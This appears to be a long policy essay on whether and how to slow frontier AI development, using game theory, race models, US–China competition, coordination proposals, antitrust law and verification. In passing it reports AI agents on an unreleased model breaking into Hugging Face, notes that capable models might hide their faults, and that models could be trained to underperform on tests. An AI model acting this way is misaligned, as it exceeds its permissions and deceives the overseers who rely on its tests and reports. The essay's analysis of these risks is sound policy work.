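If the risk is the same in every century, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth extends humanity's expected future by only a tenth of a century, however high the risk is. At a risk of 1 in 100 per century, for example, the programme adds 1/1,000 to the chance of surviving this century, after which humanity could expect another 100 centuries, so the expected gain is a tenth of a century. The programme becomes enormously valuable only if the risk soon falls a great deal and stays low.

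AI could bring about such a drop. A superintelligence that people could control might detect engineered diseases before they spread and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. If most of the danger comes from the transition to superintelligence, the danger could largely end once the transition is over. Amodei seems to have something like this in mind when he calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies less danger afterwards.

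But each new generation of AI could introduce new faults, and faster research could produce new weapons as well as new defences. Settling other planets, as Parfit hoped people would, might help if an asteroid hit the Earth. But MacAskill notes that almost two thirds of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate comes from misaligned superintelligence, which could kill everyone on two planets almost as easily as on one.

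Keeping the risk at 1 in 1,000 for many centuries would also require very durable protection. An institution strong enough to stop every dangerous project for a thousand years might also be able to make its own mistakes permanent. MacAskill counts lasting totalitarianism and agreement on the wrong moral view among the dangers that settling other planets wouldn't remove. AI might make the future safe, but nobody has shown that it would, and claims that the next few years will decide the fate of trillions of people depend on AI doing so.

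The case for preventing a disaster in our own lifetimes holds even if humanity has only a few centuries left. If the disaster would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 1/60 would save, on average, more than 130 million of the eight billion people now alive, enough to justify a great deal of effort.

### What to do with the extra time

Amodei dismisses the 2023 proposal to pause AI by asking "what would you do with the extra time". The models of that year could barely act on their own and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He says using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express reports that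 he would use the time to run AI development more reliably, improve alignment and testing, and learn more about what happens inside the models.

On this view, extra time is most useful when models are capable enough to show the important faults but too weak to do irreparable harm. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that today's models show at least some of those faults. But a more capable model might hide its faults, and then lessons from models that misbehave openly might be of limited use.

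The same reasoning could favour waiting again. In 2028 an executive could say that the models of 2026 were bacteria too. AI agents now do some safety research, which makes an extra year more productive than it would have been in 2023, but a later year would probably be more productive still.

Whether choices made now matter more than later ones depends on how likely it is that next year will be too late. MacAskill gives an example in which someone has a 60% chance of using a resource well now and an 80% chance after learning more. Suppose a slowdown has a 60% chance of going well this year and an 80% chance next year. Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below 25%, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Anyone who thinks Amodei's September warning about a botnet has more than a 25% chance of coming true should favor slowing down now, while someone who shares Erdil's median date of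 2040 for full automation could reasonably wait. The calculation assumes that the world can slow down only once. If it could do so twice, the case for starting now would be stronger, because people would learn from the first attempt how to run the second.

Amodei may also underestimate what people could have done with six months in 2023. Governments could have hired technical staff, and companies could have started letting outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic did only in autumn 2026. Amodei himself says that slowing down gives the public more time to decide how AI should be used, and the public didn't need an advanced model to do that. But people disagreed about which dangers to work on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender opposed the pause letter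 because it concentrated on hypothetical threats and ignored the ways people were already misusing AI. That argument might have taken up most of the six months.

Amodei's current proposals also seem unlikely to gain a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate their effects. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are very uncertain, but all are far short of a year or two.

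The postponement gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their training methods and then train a better model than they would have without the delay. The extra time helps safety only to the extent that people use it for safety. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks. That may be long enough to strengthen monitoring, but it is hardly long enough to find out whether people can supervise a system much more capable than they are.

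Even a slowdown of a year or two might not be enough. Lifland thinks many years are necessary to make the risk very small, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If they had a 10% chance of finding out in any given year, two extra years would give them a 19% chance of succeeding in that time. That would be well worth having, but the risk would still be much higher than Amodei hopes.

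## Whether urgency is a reason to hurry or to slow down

Donald Trump and Dario Amodei agree that whoever leads in AI will have great power over everyone else, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Trump argues that the United States must not risk its lead by slowing down, saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei wants companies in the democracies to slow down together, but only as much as their lead over China allows.

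The belief they share dates back to at least 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", as quoted in *Killer Apps* (2019) from the Washington think tank CNAS. If that is true, a country that can control what it builds has good reason to hurry. But if it might lose control, arriving first is worth less, and could be worse than arriving later alongside a rival. Whether to hurry therefore depends on the danger and on what rivals will do, as well as on the size of the prize.

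### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Amodei uses the race premise to justify building advanced AI at all, writing in September that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The employees who signed the July statement applied similar reasoning to companies. Axios reported that they said no single laboratory could slow down because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies should lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI.

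This argument works only if the worse developer would get there almost as soon without help. That is plausible among American companies, several of which can build frontier models. It is less clear for China. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow so closely. These laboratories train models on the outputs of better American ones, a technique called distillation. They also buy training data months after American companies do, at much lower prices, and copy methods others have proved. An American company that hurries to stay ahead of China therefore also speeds up Chinese development.

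Amodei replies with the idea of a race to the top, in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful by example. The best recent case is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House recommended similar steps across the industry. But Mowshowitz points out that neither company has given evaluators quite that much access. He also worries that job candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants them to praise, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

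Whether a careful newcomer does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careless leader has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 10% chance. If a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of taking the lead, the overall risk falls to 15%. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety. If that raises both companies' risks by more than a third, the overall risk passes 20% and the newcomer has done net harm. But if the careless company copies enough of the newcomer's safety practices to cut its own risk from 20% to 16%, the overall risk before the effect of competition is 13%, and competition has to raise both risks by more than half before the newcomer does net harm.

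Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field but says Anthropic's record still validates its strategy. However, nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic. The strategy also depends on which companies follow Anthropic's example. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if one major developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains. A company that doesn't care about attracting safety-minded recruits is probably the least likely to follow Anthropic's example and the most important to persuade.

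### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the disagreement more precise. In a simple game, two developers, either companies or countries, each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives your payoff as one of the developers under two different beliefs about the danger. Your rival faces the same payoffs.

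| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 3 | 0 |
| You race, confident of keeping control | 4 | 1 |
| You race, afraid of losing control | 2 | 1 |

If you are confident, you do better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces and 1 instead of 0 if it races. The rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1 each, although you could have had 3 each if you had both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. You would need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law with penalties.

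Fear of losing control cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Each side now does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival paces with probability p, pacing yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so pacing is better when p is above 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both sides to pace or for both to race, since neither gains by changing its choice alone.

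*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the dangers are so extreme. Axios called the AI labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Both descriptions could be right if they apply to people with different beliefs.

Even a moderate fear of losing control can change the game. Suppose a developer that races alone and loses control gets nothing, so that racing alone has a payoff of 4 multiplied by the chance of keeping control. If the other payoffs stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the chance of losing control passes 25%. Above that level, the more dangerous both sides think racing is, the less they have to trust each other. Just above 25%, a developer should pace only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. At 50% it needs to think this more likely than not, and at 75% a one-in-three chance is enough.

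Fear of losing control of AI can slow a race only if both sides share it. If you fear losing control but your rival doesn't, the rival will race whatever you do, and your best response is to race too. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to show the other any convincing evidence of danger. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the arguments then available were nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers stop. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task".

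Real developers also choose more than once, and danger can build up over many choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round but adds to the player's risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse once their risk exceeds about 13%. Players are still tempted to take the risk in each round, and according to the paper's title, falling behind makes unsafe choices more likely.

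### More competitors, and what they know

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

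Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if ability and risk-taking matter equally, meaning that a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
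| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages follow from very simple assumptions and aren't forecasts, so the comparisons are more useful. More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so do more teams, with one exception. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

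If every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.4 ahead with enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If a new team then arrives only 0.1 behind, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though the newcomer doesn't win. In the model, every team is equally willing to cut corners. A newcomer that refused to cut corners could avoid much of this harm, but only if the leader believed it would refuse.

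In this model, knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose their safety once and a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result by letting two firms change speed at any time. If each can see what the other is doing, a firm that abandons restraint soon faces a response. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Openness probably helps more than it harms in AI today, because companies make these decisions repeatedly and often keep their best models private for months.

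In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about their own profits. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain pacing but not an unrestrained race. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

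In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose racing together would make both firms' profits grow at 40% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If capability starts level with safety, both firms earn more by pacing than by racing when the chance of disaster from racing is above about 18% a year. That is a high threshold, but these firms ignore the harm to everyone else, and they would slow down at a lower risk if they had to pay for it. The race premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, because two selfish companies can sometimes hold back without a government forcing them to. The model has only two firms, though, so it doesn't establish whether five or six would hold back.

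### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries choosing whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Most of its authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In the philosophers' model, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how certain people are about what building superintelligence requires, and how bad losing control would be. They assume that a country that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely has a value of 1, and the harm from losing control can be much larger than that.

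They find four possible situations. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is afraid and likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on their scale of capability, so a leader that starts 0.2 ahead and pauses alone is still slightly more likely than not to win.

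| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A wider gap can therefore help or hurt. If both countries think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause regardless and the laggard then prefers to pause too. If they think it would be only 2.5 times as bad, the same lead prevents a joint pause that evenly matched countries could have agreed to, because the laggard has more to gain by racing.

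Whether countries slow down also depends on how much the loser would keep. If the loser would keep nothing, evenly matched countries start to consider a joint pause once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6. If the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning, that threshold falls to about 0.8. People who believe that the winner takes everything must therefore expect losing control to be about twice as bad before they will slow down.

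Roussel and colleagues think countries are moving towards a pause because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the views that matter most, those of the American president and the Chinese leader, because either can ignore all of it. In September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. Their model also treats each country as a single rational player that chooses once, but a government answers to voters, companies and rival officials, and can reverse its decision.

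### How talk of a race can start one

If beliefs decide which game people are playing, then talking about a race can help cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned that the pressure of a race could make developers cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more specifically that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

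The stag hunt shows how the narrative could do this. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that your rival will pace. The expected payoff is then 1.8 for pacing and 1.6 for racing, so you pace. If speeches about an AI war lower your estimate to 40%, the expected payoffs become 1.2 for pacing and 1.4 for racing, so you race, even though neither of you has built anything new or changed your goals. The rival sees you racing and concludes that it was right to distrust you.

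Winner-take-all slogans also do damage by making defeat sound worse. Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, applied the Leuven model to Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Sinha argued that these statements set the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

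There is some evidence that this is happening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, soon after the White House published a plan that began by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the wording made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American companies have also used the race to argue against regulation at home. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese AI researcher Liu Shaoshan, who said in September 2026, after Amodei's essay, that if AI decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary firm but "strategic infrastructure".

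Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. A collection of essays from Cambridge makes a similar point, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power for a single project, though a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require that.

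Calling the race a "fiction" goes too far, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. American companies are certainly racing one another. Rhetoric is more likely to intensify an existing competition than to create one. It would be just as risky to assume that China isn't racing because its official plans don't say it is.

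### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's September plan paired pacing with measures to hold China back. He wanted the US government to restrict chip sales, withhold chipmaking machines, and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", though he also hopes for an agreement with China.

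Chinese commentators saw a contradiction in Amodei's position. According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Leicht and Singer think Beijing refuses to slow down more because it fears containment than because it has a settled view of AI. They think it may change its position if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models.

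In his 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei argued that if two countries are level in AI, neither has time to be careful. But if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its models safe and still be in front. It can widen its lead either by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding China back, which leaves more. He therefore saw export controls as a way to gain time for caution, though he admitted to "real trade-offs" and said the approach might be futile.

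The formal models partly support him. Sinha correctly objects that a laggard in the Leuven model stops racing only when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it runs short of chips, but a weaker laggard also does less harm by racing. Under the assumptions behind the table above, a laggard that is 0.2 behind and races against a paused leader has a 38% chance of winning. If export controls widened the gap to 0.4, its chance of winning would fall to 8%, and the chance of a disaster would fall from about 6% to 1%.

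In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but only if enmity doesn't grow with it. If export controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before. China can also retaliate. NDTV notes that it could further restrict exports of the rare earths American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones.

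Export controls don't rule out a deal between rivals. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the United States still signed an agreement with it in 1972 to limit nuclear missiles. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles and both sides were giving up something similar, whereas a deal on AI would require China to agree to stay behind.

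The size of the lead is a more immediate problem. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the lead is probably shorter than that. The usual estimate is seven months, and ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two more because American companies often keep their best models private. If the United States spent a quarter of a seven-month lead on safety, the same share as in Amodei's example of six months out of two years, it would gain less than two months.

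China would probably slow down somewhat too, because it learns so much from American models. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less new material to copy. Limits on computing power would also set the Americans back less than people might expect. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each is worth the same, giving up half their computing power would set the Americans back a little over three months, which is a good part of their lead but not all of it.

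Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead of China to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people said they wanted tighter export controls so that the country could slow down comfortably, but none could say how large a lead it would need. Qian thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to fear that China is catching up, such as its electricity supply or its many engineers, even though neither can make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Unless the government decides in advance how large a lead is enough, it can keep widening the gap without ever using it to slow down.

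## What coordinated development would require

Before joining a coordinated slowdown, the US government would have to decide how large a lead is enough. The participants in any agreement would also have to settle what they will limit, who checks on them and what happens to one that cheats. The leaders' proposals differ widely on these points, mostly because they call for different degrees of coordination.

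In the weakest form of coordination, developers share information, such as accident reports, but otherwise carry on as before. In a stronger form, every developer's models must undergo the same tests. Shared limits go further, with all developers accepting the same ceiling on speed, computing power or capability. In the strongest form, all developers halt together.

Each degree of coordination demands more of the participants than the one below it and gives them more reason to cheat. A company that hides an accident avoids some embarrassment, but one that keeps training during a joint halt could end up leading the industry. An agreement to stop training therefore needs much stricter checks than an agreement to report accidents.

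### The proposals

Hassabis would begin with shared tests. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. The industry would provide most of the funding.

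At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. Hassabis also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

He mentions a coordinated slowdown only as something the body could arrange later, without saying what would trigger it or whether a company could refuse. Tests before release also miss dangers that arise inside a company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. A release test would have come too late to stop them.

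Self-regulation may already have failed politically. Aditya Sinha writes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that a proposed self-regulator collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business called Trump to object that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had. Nobody had built a verification system for this, so the offer did not commit Anthropic to slowing down or pausing at the time, though the company pledged to help build one.

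The employees who published the July statement also wanted help from the US government. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their only request was that the government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. They did not specify when pacing should begin, what limits it should set, or who would enforce them.

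Because the letter asked only for an option, people who disagreed about whether to use it could still sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders among the signers, and notes that SpaceX was conspicuously missing. It also reproduces an outside count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those headcounts presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

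Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the wording hid a disagreement. Time to "address emerging risks" could mean time to stop models from breaking into other companies or time to prevent human extinction. People with the first aim would probably lift a limit much sooner than people with the second.

In September Amodei set out three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps could happen in a different order, but the evaluators would be the most important means of checking compliance with the other two.

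According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of possible agreement with China. The weakest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the second strongest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the strongest is a full pause. The weapons ban should be the easiest to agree on, because neither government would have to give up its commercial AI plans. A full pause would be much harder, because China would be agreeing to stay in second place.

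Amodei's November essay would turn much of this into American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or auditors with its approval, would test the models. If one posed an unacceptable risk to society, the agency could stop its release, its training or its use inside the company.
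3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** The agency could block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its abilities.

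Unlike Hassabis's standards body, this agency could act while a model was still in training. States could also pass stricter laws. Such a law might cover the same companies as Anthropic's June framework, which is described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

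In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If AI could use each model to build the next in 30 days, a company with no waiting period would build about twelve generations a year. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 120 days and allow only three. But for a company that needs a year per generation, the same wait adds at most a quarter to the development time. The rule would therefore slow development only a little now and much more if AI research became fully automatic, although it wouldn't limit the size of each improvement.

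| Proposal | Degree | Who acts | Trigger | Who checks | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Shared tests, perhaps limits later | Frontier companies | A planned release | The body and federal agencies | Nobody at first, later the US government |
| Anthropic's June offer | Joint slowdown or halt | Developers at or near the frontier | Others verifiably doing the same | Undecided | Nobody |
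| Employees' statement | Tools for shared limits | The US and other governments | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei's three steps | Shared information up to a joint halt | Companies, democracies, then China | Varies by step | Embedded evaluators at home, undecided abroad | Governments that pass laws |
| Amodei's five principles | Shared tests and limits | Frontier companies | Training, internal use or release | Approved auditors and embedded evaluators | A government agency |

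Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that the first three would do much to constrain the laboratories. The major laboratories already test their models, and he can't see how a legislator would specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The agency's power to block a model partly addresses this objection, but the agency would still have to recognise a bad report.

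### Antitrust law

Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise it against the pause it has offered to join. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to restrict output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

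The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet safety thresholds. If each company decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement and so little legal risk. If they all sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output.

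A pause agreement needs notification requirements, checks and penalties for leaving, but a plaintiff could use each of these clauses to prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

Arguing that coordination is needed for safety may not protect AI companies in court. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But they could face years of litigation first, with triple damages if they lost. State attorneys general could also sue them even if the federal government chose not to. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that fear of such cases may deter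 companies even from testing jointly and sharing information.

Federal agencies could reduce the antitrust uncertainty by issuing guidance, and they have opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors. A statute would solve most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal order to stop aren't conspiring. That is a reason to prefer Amodei's November proposals to an agreement among companies, for which he wanted an antitrust waiver. Felstead opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

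### Defining a rate of progress

Limiting the speed of AI progress would require a unit to measure it in, and none exists. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred talk of pacing to talk of a pause. Regulators would have to limit something they can measure and hope that it tracks progress.

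Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a fixed limit on it would become less restrictive as researchers found more efficient methods. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a company could do four times as much with the same chips after two years. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so its June framework would eventually replace thresholds for computing power with thresholds for capability.

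Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but they depend on good tests, which are already running short. A developer could also stop just short of the threshold or train a model to do badly on the test.

Time is the simplest unit, because everyone can agree when 90 days have passed. But somebody still has to decide which models are enough of an advance to require a wait. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a new model. An agency could respond by adding up the improvements since the last wait, but it would still need a way to measure capability.

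### Verifying a limit

Anthropic considers a training run far easier to hide than a missile silo. The necessary chips also have ordinary uses, so finding them does little to prove that a training run is under way. As Sinha points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the US–Soviet talks that produced the 1972 agreement on missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles but can't measure the rate of self-improvement. The 1972 agreement also left a gap by capping launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. Companies under a cap on chips would have a similar incentive to get more out of every chip.

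The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests that when governments can't check everything, they ban only what they can check. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI treaty like this might limit the size of data centres and the release of new models while leaving private research alone. That could reduce some dangers but do little to slow AI self-improvement.

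Governments have sometimes accepted much closer inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each kept inspectors permanently at the gates of a missile plant in the other's territory. Anthropic cites the treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle. But it adds that countries took decades to build such systems and the trust behind them, and that there won't be that much time with AI.

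Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. Suppose a company gains six months on its rivals if it secretly trains a model without being caught, but loses twelve months if inspectors catch it. On average, the company benefits from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If a secret run could instead put the company three years ahead, inspectors would need more than a 75% chance of catching it. Verification therefore has to be strictest if the participants believe that a small lead can become permanent, as several of the AI executives do.

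Embedded evaluators could do much of this work inside American companies. Amodei compares them to bank examiners, but Sinha notes that bank examiners work for the government, while AI companies invite their evaluators and contract with them. An American law could fix this by letting the agency appoint and pay the evaluators, but it couldn't put them inside a Chinese laboratory without China's consent.

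### Deciding when a limit ends

Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met, but its own offer specifies none of these. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, work resumes once a model meets thresholds that the developers set beforehand, which makes it harder to change the terms during the pause. But the developers would be pausing partly because they don't know what a safe model looks like, and they would need to know that to set the thresholds.

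The choice of judge matters because a longer halt hurts the leader most and may give a company that is behind time to catch up. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a lagging company might even welcome failing a test if that also stopped the leader. A government agency would have less commercial interest in the result, though it would face pressure from voters and from the race with China. For a deal between countries, the obvious forum is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any decision.

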